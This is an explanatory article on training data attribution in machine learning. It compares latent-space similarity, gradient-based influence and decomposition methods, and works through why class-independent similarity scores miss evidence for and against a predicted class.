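# Explaining predictions by similar training examples in latent space, and what is lost when the predicted class is ignored

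## What does it mean to attribute a prediction to training data?

Training data attribution scores each example in a model's training set by how much it bears on a given prediction. It complements the more common kind of explanation, which marks the parts of an input, such as pixels or words, that a prediction depends on. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) lists debugging, data curation and paying the data's rights holders among the uses of attribution. The idea is older than deep learning. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces it to the statistics of linear regression, where a single outlier can move a fitted line arbitrarily far and statisticians wanted to know which data point caused this.

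One way to produce such scores for a neural network with little compute is to measure how close each training example's internal representation is to the input's, then show the closest examples. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) illustrate the resulting explanation with a picture of a cat, where the answer is cat because "similar images I saw in the past were also cat". Whether that explains the prediction depends on what an attribution is meant to account for, and researchers have wanted different things.

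### From a photograph to a class

Many image classifiers have two parts. The feature extractor comprises every layer except the last. It turns an input $x$ into a vector of activations $h = f(x)$, the embedding, and the space in which embeddings lie is the latent space. The last layer is linear. It holds one weight vector $w_c$ and one constant $b_c$ for each class $c$, and from these it computes a raw score per class, the logit:

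$$s_c = w_c^\top h + b_c$$

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, $p_c = e^{s_c} / \sum_k e^{s_k}$, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. The embedding $h$ is small compared with the network. *DualXDA* (Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues, 2024) trains a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on a dataset of animal photographs. This network has about 25.6 million parameters, but $h$ has only 2,048 entries.

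Suppose a classifier has three classes and gives a photograph logits of 5 for wolf, 4 for fox and 1 for deer. The probabilities are 72, 27 and 1 percent, so it predicts wolf. The photograph affects the logits only through the vector $h$, which is the same for every class. The wolf and fox logits differ only because the last layer has different weights and constants for each class.

### Evidence for a class and against it

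Yolcu and colleagues define an attribution for a single prediction as a function $\tau_c(x, i)$, which gives the relevance of training example $i$ to the model's output for class $c$ on test input $x$. The class $c$, called the explained class, is usually the predicted one but need not be. Hammoudeh and Lowd allow a test input to have any label, true or false. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) uses a looser definition in which the test query's label is optional.

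For the photograph above, "why wolf?" and "why did fox come so close?" are separate questions, and the same training example can affect their answers in opposite ways. A picture of a fox with a similar muzzle may count against wolf and for fox. The sign of an example's attribution score shows whether it is a proponent, which raises the score of the explained class, or an opponent, which lowers it. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the size of the attribution score represents the strength of the effect in either direction.

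Yolcu and colleagues give a real example of this. A network classified a photograph as a wolf, and they computed signed scores for the training set with wolf as the explained class. The strongest proponents were wolves in grassy or leafy surroundings, and the strongest opponents were all foxes. When they traced the scores back to regions of the image, the eyes and snout accounted for much of the negative part. The foxes in the training set had faces like this wolf's, which made the face poor evidence for wolf. The example shows that signed scores can reveal evidence against a prediction, but it is a single picture chosen as an illustration, so we can't infer from it how often opponents are this instructive.

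Researchers measure whether a training example helps or hurts a prediction against different quantities. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) calls an example a proponent if it reduces the loss on the test input, where the loss is the penalty for a wrong or unsure answer. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) explains the class score instead, and calls examples excitatory or inhibitory. Pruthi and colleagues point out that the two conventions agree when the model is right and give opposite signs when it is wrong. Suppose the model classifies a photograph of a fox as a wolf. A training image of a wolf that raises the wolf logit is excitatory for that prediction, but it is also an opponent because it increases the loss against the true label.

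Computing the loss for the predicted class avoids the clash. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) does this for text classifiers. A positive score then means that we would expect the model to be less confident in its prediction if it had been trained without that example.

Even then, a logit and a loss are different targets. If a training example raised the wolf and fox logits by one point each, the wolf logit would go from 5 to 6, but the probability of wolf would rise only from 72 to 73 percent. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed exact effects for a simple classifier of clothing images. They found that ranking training examples by their effect on the logit gave a significantly different order from ranking them by their effect on the loss.

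### Similarity, composition and absence

A ranked list of training examples looks the same regardless of the method that produced it. It may contain the examples that the model represents as similar to the input, those whose contributions make up the model's score, or those whose absence from training would have changed the prediction.

Similarity is the most modest of these. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) build retrieval of similar training data into a language model and state that they do not seek causation with it. They distinguish it from two other attributions in the same model, one that breaks the output down into contributions from concepts and one that measures the effect of removing an input word. For retrieval, they require only that the examples be similar in the model's own representation, which holds if the same encoder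 finds the examples and feeds the prediction.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes sources that match the content of an output, whichever model produced it, from training sources that contributed to a particular model's output. Similarity in latent space falls somewhere between the two. It uses only training examples and measures distances in the model's own representations, but it doesn't compute what the model would have predicted without those examples. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) also lists similarity and causal influence as separate criteria.

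Attribution by composition breaks a prediction into contributions from training examples. Yeh and colleagues showed that a logit can equal a sum with one term for each training example. Each term is the dot product of the training and test embeddings, multiplied by a weight that depends on the training example and the class. A training photograph therefore contributes much to the wolf logit only if it resembles the test photograph and has a large weight for wolf. If that weight is negative, the resemblance lowers the logit.

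They applied this to a network that had labelled an antelope as a deer. Some of the most inhibitory training examples showed antelopes beside other animals and were labelled as the other animal. This labelling is a fault in the dataset and a plausible reason why the network did not predict antelope.

The sum is exact only if the last layer was trained with a penalty on large weights, to a point where the gradient of the loss is zero. For other networks, Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer to match the original network's outputs, and the contributions then describe the refitted network. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the two networks' outputs had a correlation of almost 1.

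In the causal sense, attributing a prediction to a training example means asking how the prediction would change if the model had never had that example. Koh and Liang posed this question in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), which brought influence functions to deep learning. An exact answer requires retraining the model for every example, whereas an influence function estimates the answer from gradients and the curvature of the loss. The true value is not fixed either, because even the random seed of a training run can significantly affect an example's influence, as Hammoudeh and Lowd note.

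The three can give very different results when the training set contains near-duplicates. Suppose it contains ten almost identical shots of one wolf, all very close to the test photograph in latent space. A similarity list puts all ten at the top. A decomposition of the wolf logit gives each a share that depends on its weight. Removing one and retraining probably changes nothing, because nine remain, but removing all ten might change a lot. Pruthi and colleagues criticize leaving out one example at a time for this reason. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* warns of the opposite error, in which methods that judge a group by adding up individual scores can count near-duplicates several times.

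Ranking training examples by estimated causal influence also does not guarantee that the top examples will look relevant. Sindlinger and colleagues removed from a text corpus all sentences with a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact. They trained small language models with and without those sentences to check that the models had learned the property from them, then tested whether influence estimates could identify the sentences. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always have the property itself. The number that did varied with the property, model size and estimation method.

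Before judging an attribution method's estimates, one has to settle what quantity they should measure. If the nearest neighbours of the photograph all have the label wolf, the list makes a convincing explanation, but it doesn't show whether the prediction would survive their removal. Similarly, a similarity score that predicts the results of retraining badly may still measure similarity well. Li and colleagues call this second situation a specification mismatch, and distinguish it from approximation error, where a method estimates the right quantity inaccurately. In their clothing experiment, the exact effect of removing an example and the exact effect of giving it more weight produced different rankings. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) also concludes, from earlier work on influence functions, that the target should be settled before the estimate is judged.

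### Four families of method

Yolcu and colleagues sort the existing methods into four groups by how they produce their scores.

Similarity methods compare the test input with each training example, usually through their embeddings, and rank the examples by closeness. The intuition is that a prediction should depend on training examples with similar latent representations.

Gradient methods estimate how training on an example changes the model's parameters, and how that change affects the loss or score on the test input. They include influence functions and simpler scores that compare the loss gradients of the training and test examples, either at the end of training or at several points during it.

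Surrogate methods replace part of the network, typically the last layer, with a simpler model whose output splits into one contribution per training example. Examples are the decomposition by Yeh and colleagues and DualDA, proposed by Yolcu and colleagues. DualDA uses a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends on a limited number of training examples.

Retraining methods train the model again on altered versions of the training set and record how the prediction changes. They most directly test what the model would predict if particular examples were absent, but they require so much computation that researchers mostly use them as a baseline for judging other methods.

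Other authors divide the methods differently. Hammoudeh and Lowd use two main categories, retraining and gradient, and put the decomposition by Yeh and colleagues in the second. Deng and colleagues organise their survey around influence functions, marginal contributions, training dynamics and simulators, and put similarity under "others". The fourfold division above is useful here because it separates out the methods that don't use the predicted class.

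Yolcu and colleagues call similarity-based attributions "class-unspecific" because the measured similarity is independent of the predicted class. The photograph's embedding helps determine the prediction, but once the two embeddings are fixed, the score is the same whether the class is wolf or fox. In the notation above, $\tau_c(x, i)$ has the same value for every $c$. The gradient methods in their comparison are class-specific, even where the score is a cosine, because the gradient at the test input is the gradient of a loss for a stated class.

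A dot product of embeddings also ignores the training example's own label. Li and colleagues show this by constructing a training step for which the dot product would be the exact causal effect. The step freezes the feature extractor and slightly raises a linear output at the training example, whatever its label. The effect is how far the output then rises at the test input. No one trains a classifier that way. Under such a step, training examples labelled "fox" and "wolf" with the same embedding would support the prediction "wolf" equally.

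## How are similar training examples found, and why should they explain a prediction?

An explanation by embedding similarity needs only the activations that a trained network computes anyway. It involves no retraining and no gradients, and the same steps work for any classifier with a layer before its output:

1. Choose the layer whose activations will serve as the embedding.
2. Run every training example through the network once and store its embedding $h_i$ alongside its label.
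3. Run the test input through the same network to get its embedding $h$.
4. Compute a similarity score between $h$ and each stored $h_i$.
5. Sort the training examples by score.
6. Show the top $k$, usually with their labels.

Steps 1 and 2 happen once, and the rest repeat for each new test input. A ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 entries, so a training set of 50,000 images produces about 102 million numbers, which take up roughly 410 megabytes at four bytes each.

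The usual choice of layer is the last one before the output. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, found the nearest training image to each of 1,000 test images by cosine similarity at several layers, and checked whether its label matched the class the network predicted. On CIFAR-10, the label matched the prediction for 33 percent of images at the first layer, 76 percent after the main blocks and 88 percent at the last two layers. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, agreement rose from 96 percent at the first layer to almost 100 percent at the last.

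Using more layers to measure similarity is not necessarily better. Hanawa and colleagues ranked training examples once with a trained network and once with a randomly initialised one, because a score that reflects what the network learned should give different rankings. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity passed this test at the last hidden layer, but both failed when applied to the combined activations of all hidden layers and when applied to raw inputs. Raw pixels don't depend on what the network has learned, so distances between them can describe only the dataset.

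### Three measures of closeness

The three common scores are the negative squared Euclidean distance, the cosine and the dot product:

$$-\|h - h_i\|^2, \qquad \frac{h^\top h_i}{\|h\|\,\|h_i\|}, \qquad h^\top h_i$$

They can disagree completely. Suppose embeddings have only two entries, the test input's embedding is $(1,1)$, and there are three training points:

| Training point | Euclidean distance | Cosine | Dot product |
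|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 2) | 1.00 | 0.949 | 3 |
| B = (3, 3) | 2.83 | 1.000 | 6 |
| C = (6, 1) | 5.00 | 0.814 | 7 |

Euclidean distance ranks A first, cosine ranks B first and the dot product ranks C first. If A were a wolf, B a fox and C a deer, the user would see a different animal at the top of the list with each measure.

B ranks first by cosine because it points in exactly the same direction as the test embedding, and cosine ignores length. The dot product equals the cosine multiplied by both lengths, so C's length makes up for its poor angle. For the same reason, a training example with a very long embedding can rank first for many unrelated inputs.

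Expanding the squared distance shows when the disagreement disappears:

$$\|h - h_i\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + \|h_i\|^2 - 2\,h^\top h_i$$

For a given test input, $\|h\|$ is fixed. If all training embeddings also have the same length, only the dot product varies between training examples, so all three scores rank them in the same order.

Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) note in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* that the number of operations needed for each score is proportional to the length of the embedding. For a ResNet-50, that means about 2,000 multiplications per pair, and about 100 million to search 50,000 images. For much larger training sets, a search index can avoid comparing the input with every example. Locality-sensitive hashing, for example, uses hash functions that tend to put similar vectors in the same bucket, so the exact score is needed only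 for training examples in the test input's bucket.

### From case-based reasoning to deep networks

The idea comes from case-based reasoning, in which a system solves a new problem by retrieving similar old ones. In 1999 Caruana and colleagues proposed explaining a neural network's prediction with the training cases closest to it. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) reports that Caruana's team measured Euclidean distance between the activations of the last hidden units, because a distance between raw inputs would have ignored the model. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) surveyed 1,102 papers and found a fragmented literature on what it calls twin systems, in which a neural network makes the prediction and a case-based system explains it.

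Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, applied the idea to deep networks and used the neighbours to make predictions as well as explain them. At every layer, their method finds the 75 training examples closest to the input by cosine. For each candidate class, it counts the neighbours with a different label across all layers and compares this count with the counts for held-out inputs whose true classes are known. The method predicts the best-supported class and uses the degree of that support to measure how well the training data supports the prediction. On three image tasks, its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the original networks'.

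Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, applied nearest neighbours to the language models BERT and RoBERTa, which classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used the last layer's vector at a marker that represents the whole input as the embedding. They standardised each entry using its mean and standard deviation across the training set, then measured Euclidean distance. Nearer neighbours got more weight in a vote over the classes, and this vote replaced the network's prediction whenever the network's confidence fell below a threshold.

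In one example from Rajani and colleagues, the nearest training examples suggested why BERT wrongly predicted that two sentences contradicted each other. The first sentence described a man in a white and an orange shirt jumping into the air, and the second stated that his feet were off the ground. The four nearest training pairs had little to do with jumping, but all of them mentioned colours and were labelled "contradiction". The researchers suspected that the model had learned to associate colour words with contradiction. A separate method, which perturbs the input to find out which words matter, also picked out the colours, so the evidence was more than a pattern that a reader noticed in four examples.

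In both of these systems the neighbours' labels can decide the output, so a list of neighbours partly describes how the system reached its answer. An ordinary classifier does not look up stored examples to make a prediction. Dodge (2022), in *Position*, therefore argues that explanations by similar cases are sound only if the model is a nearest-neighbour classifier or something like one, and are otherwise misleading about how the model works. On CIFAR-10, a nearest-neighbour classifier agreed with the network 88 percent of the time, which partly answers this objection. But the two can agree for different reasons, and they disagreed on about one image in eight.

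### Why close embeddings should matter

A better defence of the method starts from the output layer. Because this layer is linear, two inputs with close embeddings must get close logits. Subtracting the logit of training example $x_i$ from that of test input $x$ cancels the constant $b_c$, which leaves

$$|s_c(x) - s_c(x_i)| = |w_c^\top (h - h_i)| \le \|w_c\|\,\|h - h_i\|$$

The inequality holds because a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. Suppose the weight vector for wolf has length 2, and a training photograph lies 0.25 away from a test photograph whose wolf logit is 5. The training photograph's wolf logit must be between 4.5 and 5.5.

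The same reasoning can guarantee that two inputs get the same predicted class. Suppose the test photograph's logits are 5 for wolf and 4 for fox, a margin of 1. The margin is also a linear function of the embedding, with weights $w_{\text{wolf}} - w_{\text{fox}}$. If this weight vector has length 2, the margin can change by at most twice the distance between the embeddings. Every training photograph whose embedding is less than 0.5 from the test photograph's therefore also gets a higher logit for wolf than for fox. If the corresponding condition holds for every other class too, the network classifies all of these photographs as wolves.

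The output layer must therefore produce nearly the same output for an input and its nearest neighbours, whether or not they look alike, and the closer they are, the smaller the possible difference. If the neighbours share an odd feature, as the colour words did for BERT, it is reasonable to ask whether the embedding encodes that feature and whether the prediction depends on it.

Dodge points out that the same distance can be harmless far from a decision boundary but enough to change the decision near one. With a margin of 4 instead of 1, the safe radius in the example would be 2 instead of 0.5. A list of the top ten examples usually shows neither the distances nor the margin, so the user can't tell whether the distances are large enough to change the decision.

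The guarantee also depends on using Euclidean distance. Point B in the table has a cosine of 1 with the test embedding but is three times as long. With a weight vector of $(2,3)$ and no constant, the test input's logit would be 5 and B's would be 15. A high cosine gives close logits only if the lengths are also similar, and a high dot product does not ensure close logits.

Two inputs can also have very similar logits but be far apart in latent space. An embedding has 2,048 entries and there are only three classes, so it can move in at least 2,045 independent directions without changing any logit. Differences along those directions add to the distance just as much as differences that affect the prediction. A training example with exactly the same logits as the test input may therefore be too far away to be selected as similar.

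### Closeness and the origin of the weights

The bound describes the trained network. It does not show that a neighbour helped to produce the weight vector $w_c$. The same bound would hold for a wolf photograph that was not in the training set but whose embedding was just as close to the test photograph's, even though that wolf photograph could not have contributed to $w_c$.

Training builds $w_c$ in many small steps, each of which depends on the examples used in that step and the state of the network. A nearby training example may have moved the weights a lot or hardly at all. It may also have shaped the earlier layers, which the bound treats as fixed. Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who tested similarity as a low-compute substitute for more complex methods, state that there is "no guarantee that similarity reflects 'influence' at all".

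An example's similarity to the input can differ from its influence on the prediction, partly because influence depends on when the example is used in training. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, study the effect of leaving one example out of a single training step while the rest of the run goes ahead as before. Their analysis implies that an early text about quantum computing loses more of its influence if many similar texts follow it than if few do, because the later texts can teach the model the same things. When they trained a language model with 410 million parameters, average influence was high very briefly at the start, then low for a long time, and rose again towards the end.

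If a model sees two identical copies of a text at different points in training, both have the same embedding in the final model, so they are equally similar to any test input, even though their effects on the model may differ. Wang and colleagues criticize influence functions for giving duplicates equal scores in the same way, but the criticism applies to any score computed only from the final model.

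### Changing the distances without changing the predictions

Even as a description of the finished network, distance in latent space is less well defined than it looks. Let $W$ be the matrix whose rows are the class weight vectors $w_c$, and let $A$ be any invertible matrix. Then

$$Wh + b = (WA^{-1})(Ah) + b$$

A network with embeddings $Ah$ and output weights $WA^{-1}$ gives every input the same logits as one with embeddings $h$ and output weights $W$, but the distances and angles between its embeddings can be quite different.

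Rescaling the axes of the latent space can change which training point is most similar to a test input, yet leave the logits unchanged if the output weights are rescaled to match. A test embedding of $(1,1)$ has a cosine of 0.707 with both of the training points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so they tie. Stretching the first axis threefold moves the test embedding to $(3,1)$ and the first training point to $(3,0)$, while the second stays at $(0,1)$. The cosines are now 0.949 and 0.316. Dividing the first output weight of every class by three keeps the logits the same. For example, if wolf originally had weights $(6,2)$, the test input's logit was $6 + 2 = 8$. The new weights are $(2,2)$, and the logit is still $2 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 1 = 8$. Stretching the second axis instead would have put the other training point first.

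The stretch also changes how Euclidean distance and the dot product rank the training points. Before it, both points were at distance 1 from the test embedding and had a dot product of 1 with it. Afterwards, the distances are 1 and 3, and the dot products are 9 and 1. The bound from the output layer holds in both versions because the stretch also changes the lengths of the weight vectors, so the bound can't determine which set of neighbours is right.

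An ordinary network can be stretched this way without changing its design. Many networks use units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. Tripling such a unit's incoming weights and constant triples its output, and dividing its outgoing weights by three cancels the effect on later layers.

Whether training determines the scale of each axis depends on regularisation, the penalties added to the training objective to prevent overfitting. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed this for matrix factorisation, a linear model common in recommender systems. The model gives each user and each item an embedding, and their dot product predicts whether the user will choose the item. Multiplying one coordinate of every user embedding by some factor, and dividing the same coordinate of every item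 embedding by it, changes no prediction.

Steck and colleagues compared two penalties. The first applies only to the product of the two learned matrices. Rescaling leaves this product unchanged, so every rescaled solution is equally good and the cosines between items are arbitrary. In one special case, an allowed rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero, which would mean that each item resembles only itself. The second penalty applies to the user and item embeddings separately. This fixes the solution except for rotations, which do not affect cosines.

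Suppose that in a single coordinate a user has the value 1 and an item the value 4, so their product contributes 4 to the prediction. Doubling the user's value and halving the item's makes both 2 and leaves the contribution at 4. A penalty on the square of the product is 16 in both cases. Separate penalties on the squares add up to $1 + 16 = 17$ before the change and $4 + 4 = 8$ after it, so training with separate penalties favours the balanced version.

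Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters to show the size of the effect. When the penalty was on the product, three reasonable choices of scale produced very different patterns of similarity between the same items. Separate penalties give unique cosines, but they caution that whether these cosines best capture similarity of meaning remains an open question.

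Their proofs cover only linear models, but they expect deep networks to have similar problems or worse, because these combine several kinds of regularisation that may differ between layers. Weight decay, which penalises the squares of all weights, resembles the separate penalties. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, resembles the penalty on the product. A classifier trained with weight decay is therefore unlikely to end up with an arbitrary scale, but its scale is partly a side effect of the penalty settings.

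#### Replies and follow-ups in 2026

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the mathematics but attributes the problem to the training objective, not the cosine. If training forces every embedding to have length 1, the axes can't be rescaled freely, because stretching one would change those lengths. Cosine and Euclidean distance then also give identical rankings. Several models for comparing images or sentences are trained this way. Normalising the embeddings after training doesn't help, because the stretch has already changed their directions.

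This defence does little for most classifiers, because they don't constrain the length of their embeddings during training. Bouhsine lists deep networks with weight decay and dropout among the cases where the warning applies. He also suggests using the plain dot product because rescaling leaves it unchanged, but that holds only for the product between a user and an item, which corresponds to the product of an embedding and a class's weights. An explanation by similar examples compares two embeddings, which correspond to two items, and rescaling can change their dot product, as in the example where the dot products went from 1 and 1 to 9 and 1.

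Cain (2026) tested the argument on classifiers in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*. He trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, multiplied its last hidden embeddings by an invertible matrix, and adjusted the output weights to compensate, so all predictions stayed the same. When the matrix stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, the nearest neighbour changed for about 37 percent of images. The average overlap between the old and new lists of ten neighbours, measured as shared members divided by all members of either list, was 0.63, or roughly two or three replacements per list. When the matrix was a pure rotation, the cosine similarities did not change.

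Cain inserted these matrices by hand, into a network with an accuracy of only 68 percent. His results show that a model's predictions do not determine its neighbours, but they don't show how much neighbours vary between networks that people train in practice. The stretched network also has different internal representations, so its neighbours may reasonably differ if the aim is to describe one particular latent space. The difference is harder to justify if the list of neighbours is supposed to explain why an input got its predicted class, because the stretch doesn't change that.

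Cain's proposed remedy is whitening, which rescales the latent space so that the embeddings vary equally in every direction. If $\Sigma$ is the average of $hh^\top$ over the data, and is invertible, whitening replaces $h$ with $\Sigma^{-1/2}h$, and the dot product of two embeddings becomes $h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h_i$. An invertible matrix $A$ then has no effect:

$$(Ah)^\top (A \Sigma A^\top)^{-1} (Ah_i) = h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h_i$$

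Rajani and colleagues used a simpler version, standardisation. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation undoes a stretch along the axes, including the threefold one above, but not a transformation that mixes the axes.

Whitening gives a unique answer, but as with separate penalties, it may not be the most useful one. In Cain's experiment with handwritten digits, the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$, which measure how much the embeddings vary in different directions, ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6. Whitening gives all of these directions equal weight, even if the smallest variations are mostly noise. Cain didn't test whether whitened neighbours explain predictions better.

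Shifting the whole latent space causes a related problem. Suppose two embeddings are $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$. Their cosine is 0.98, although they differ only in the second entry, where they are opposites. Subtracting their average, $(10,0)$, changes the cosine to $-1$, but every prediction stays the same if the constants $b_c$ are adjusted to match. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the upper layers of BERT and other language models give high cosines even to unrelated items. It also notes that a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another. A cosine of 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that two examples are close unless we know what cosine a random pair would have.

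### Hubs

Some training examples appear in many lists of nearest neighbours simply because of where they lie. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) studies how often each point in a dataset is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the other points. The average is always $k$, since every point has $k$ neighbours, but the counts become very uneven in a space with many dimensions. A few points, called hubs, are neighbours of very many others. *Nearest neighbors in high-dimensional data* (2009) describes this as an inherent property of high-dimensional vector spaces.

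Hubs arise because distances become more alike as dimensions are added. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between random points from a normal distribution. In 300 dimensions most distances were around 25 and none were below 20. When all distances are so similar, a small advantage decides which point is nearest. Being close to the centre of the data provides such an advantage, because the average squared distance from a point $z$ to a random data point $y$ with mean $\mu$ is

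$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z - y\|^2 = \|z - \mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|y - \mu\|^2$$

The second term is the same for every $z$, so a point near the mean is slightly closer to the other points on average. It can become the nearest neighbour of many points while being far from all of them.

Current image embeddings have hubs too. *GICDM* (2026) measured them in several image encoders. The least affected case was ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with embeddings from the DINOv2 model. Even there, the 1 percent of images that appeared most often among other images' five nearest neighbours appeared more than 20 times each, over four times the average. Another 10 percent never appeared. Without hubs, the top 1 percent would appear slightly more than twice as often as average, and less than 1 percent of images would never appear.

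A user could therefore see the same training image offered as an explanation for many unrelated predictions. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes the same risk in search systems, where hubs can appear in the results of unrelated queries. Other training examples might never appear in any explanation, however much they affected the model. The figures for DINOv2 don't show how serious this is for a particular classifier, whose last layer may group images tightly by class. A simple check is to produce lists of similar examples for many test inputs and count how often each training example appears.

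Poché and colleagues point out a further problem with sparse data, which is that the procedure returns $k$ examples even if none of them are close. If the training set contains nothing like the test input, even the top-ranked examples may be distant, and a ranked row of pictures doesn't show how distant they are.

### Using another model's embeddings

The argument from the output layer applies only to embeddings from the model being explained, because that model's logits are not a linear function of another model's embeddings. A different model, especially one built to judge similarity, may well find examples that look more relevant to a human reader.

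Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran an experiment that shows what is lost when the predicted class is ignored. They trained a BERT model to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Such models often learn the faulty shortcut of answering yes when the two sentences share many words. The researchers selected test cases where the model had made this mistake and checked whether the top-ranked training examples also shared many words, as one would expect of examples that taught the shortcut.

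The average overlap in randomly chosen training examples was 0.40. When the search used the model's own embeddings with Euclidean distance or cosine similarity, the top-ranked example had an average overlap of 0.56. With the dot product, it was only 0.44. Embeddings from Sentence-BERT, a model made for comparing sentences but not trained on the task, gave an overlap of 0.38 or 0.39 with all three measures, no better than chance.

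Sentence-BERT was presumably good at finding sentences with related meanings, but the mistake had nothing to do with meaning. It would also have returned the same list if the model being explained had never learned the shortcut.

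## What does a score leave out when it ignores the predicted class?

An embedding similarity score is the same for every class, even when the embeddings come from the right model. We can see what it leaves out by comparing it with a score that uses the same embeddings but depends on the class, such as the dot product of two loss gradients. At the output layer, this gradient score is the dot product of the embeddings multiplied by a second factor, which embedding similarity leaves out.

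### The gradient at the output layer

Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p_y$ for an example with label $y$. The loss is 0.69 if the network gives the label a probability of 50 percent, and 0.01 if it gives 99 percent. Written in terms of the logits, the loss is

$$L = -s_y + \log \sum_k e^{s_k}$$

Raising the logit $s_c$ slightly changes the second term at a rate of $p_c$. It also changes the first term at a rate of $-1$, but only if $c$ is the label. The derivative is therefore

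$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_c} = p_c - [y = c]$$

where the bracket is 1 if $c$ is the label and 0 otherwise. These derivatives, one per class, form a vector $r$ called the residual. Suppose a training photograph has the label fox, and the network gives it probabilities of 0.45 for wolf, 0.50 for fox and 0.05 for cat. Its residual is $(0.45, -0.50, 0.05)$. The entry at the label is never positive, the others are never negative, and together they add up to zero.

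Because $s_c = w_c^\top h + b_c$, the gradient of the loss for the weight vector $w_c$ is $r_c h$. For two examples with residuals $r$ and $r'$ and embeddings $h$ and $h'$, the dot product of the gradients over all the output weights is

$$\sum_c (r_c h)^\top (r'_c h') = (r^\top r')\,(h^\top h')$$

Hanawa and colleagues derived this factorisation for logistic regression, where $h$ is the input itself. *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) gives the same factorisation for the last layer of a deep network. Including the constants $b_c$ only adds 1 to $h^\top h'$, because they act like weights on an extra embedding entry that always equals 1.

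The dot product of two embeddings includes only the second factor. The explained class appears only in the first, through the test input's residual $r$. Switching the explanation from "wolf" to "fox" means computing the test input's loss as if its label were fox instead of wolf, which changes $r$ but not $h$.

### The cosine version, and the case of two classes

The length of each gradient is $\|r\|\,\|h\|$, so the cosine also factorises:

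$$\cos(\text{gradients}) = \cos(r, r')\,\cos(h, h')$$

With two classes, the first factor, the cosine between the two residuals, can only be $+1$ or $-1$. If the network gives the label a probability of $p$, the residual is $-(1-p)$ at the label and $1-p$ at the other class, so all residuals lie on one line. Two residuals point the same way if their examples share a label and in opposite directions if they don't. The gradient cosine of a two-class model is therefore the embedding cosine, with its sign flipped when the labels differ.

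This also explains a result from Hanawa and colleagues. They merged the classes of several datasets into two, then checked whether the top-ranked training example came from the same original class as the test input. The cosine between residuals did no better than chance on its own, because with two classes it is $+1$ for every training example with the predicted label and so can't rank one above another. The embedding is needed to find a relevant example within the predicted class.

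With more than two classes, the cosine between residuals can take values between the two extremes. It is still never negative for two examples with the same label, but for different labels it depends on how the network distributes the rest of the probability. Nguyen and colleagues consider the simple case in which the network gives every example's label the same probability and spreads the remainder evenly over the other classes. With ten classes and a probability of 91 percent on each label, the product $r^\top r'$ is 0.009 for two examples with the same label and $-0.001$ for two with different labels, so the cosine in the second case is only $-1/9$.

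Real networks rarely spread the remaining probability so evenly over the other classes. If a network gives a photograph of a wolf only a moderate probability of being a wolf, most of the rest probably goes to similar animals such as foxes, not to lorries. For a wolf and a fox that the network partly confuses with each other, the residuals are nearly opposite, much as in the two-class case. Such pairs are also likely to be close in latent space, so the missing factor can be large for exactly those examples with different labels that appear in a list of neighbours.

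### One training step on each of three photographs

The effect on a single logit is easier to interpret than a product of gradients. Suppose the network takes one gradient step on training example $i$, with learning rate $\eta$, and only the output weights change. The weight vector $w_c$ becomes $w_c - \eta\, r_{ic} h_i$, and the logit for class $c$ at the test input changes by

$$\Delta s_c = \eta\,\bigl([y_i = c] - p_{ic}\bigr)\,(h_i^\top h)$$

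Here $p_{ic}$ is the probability that the network gives class $c$ for the training example, not for the test input.

Suppose three training photographs lie near a test photograph, and all embeddings have length 1. The dot product then equals the cosine, and Euclidean distance ranks the training photographs in the same order.

| Training photograph | Label | Probabilities (wolf, fox, cat) | Similarity | Effect on "wolf" | Effect on "fox" |
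|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fox | 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.43 | +0.48 |
| B | wolf | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.90 | +0.27 | −0.23 |
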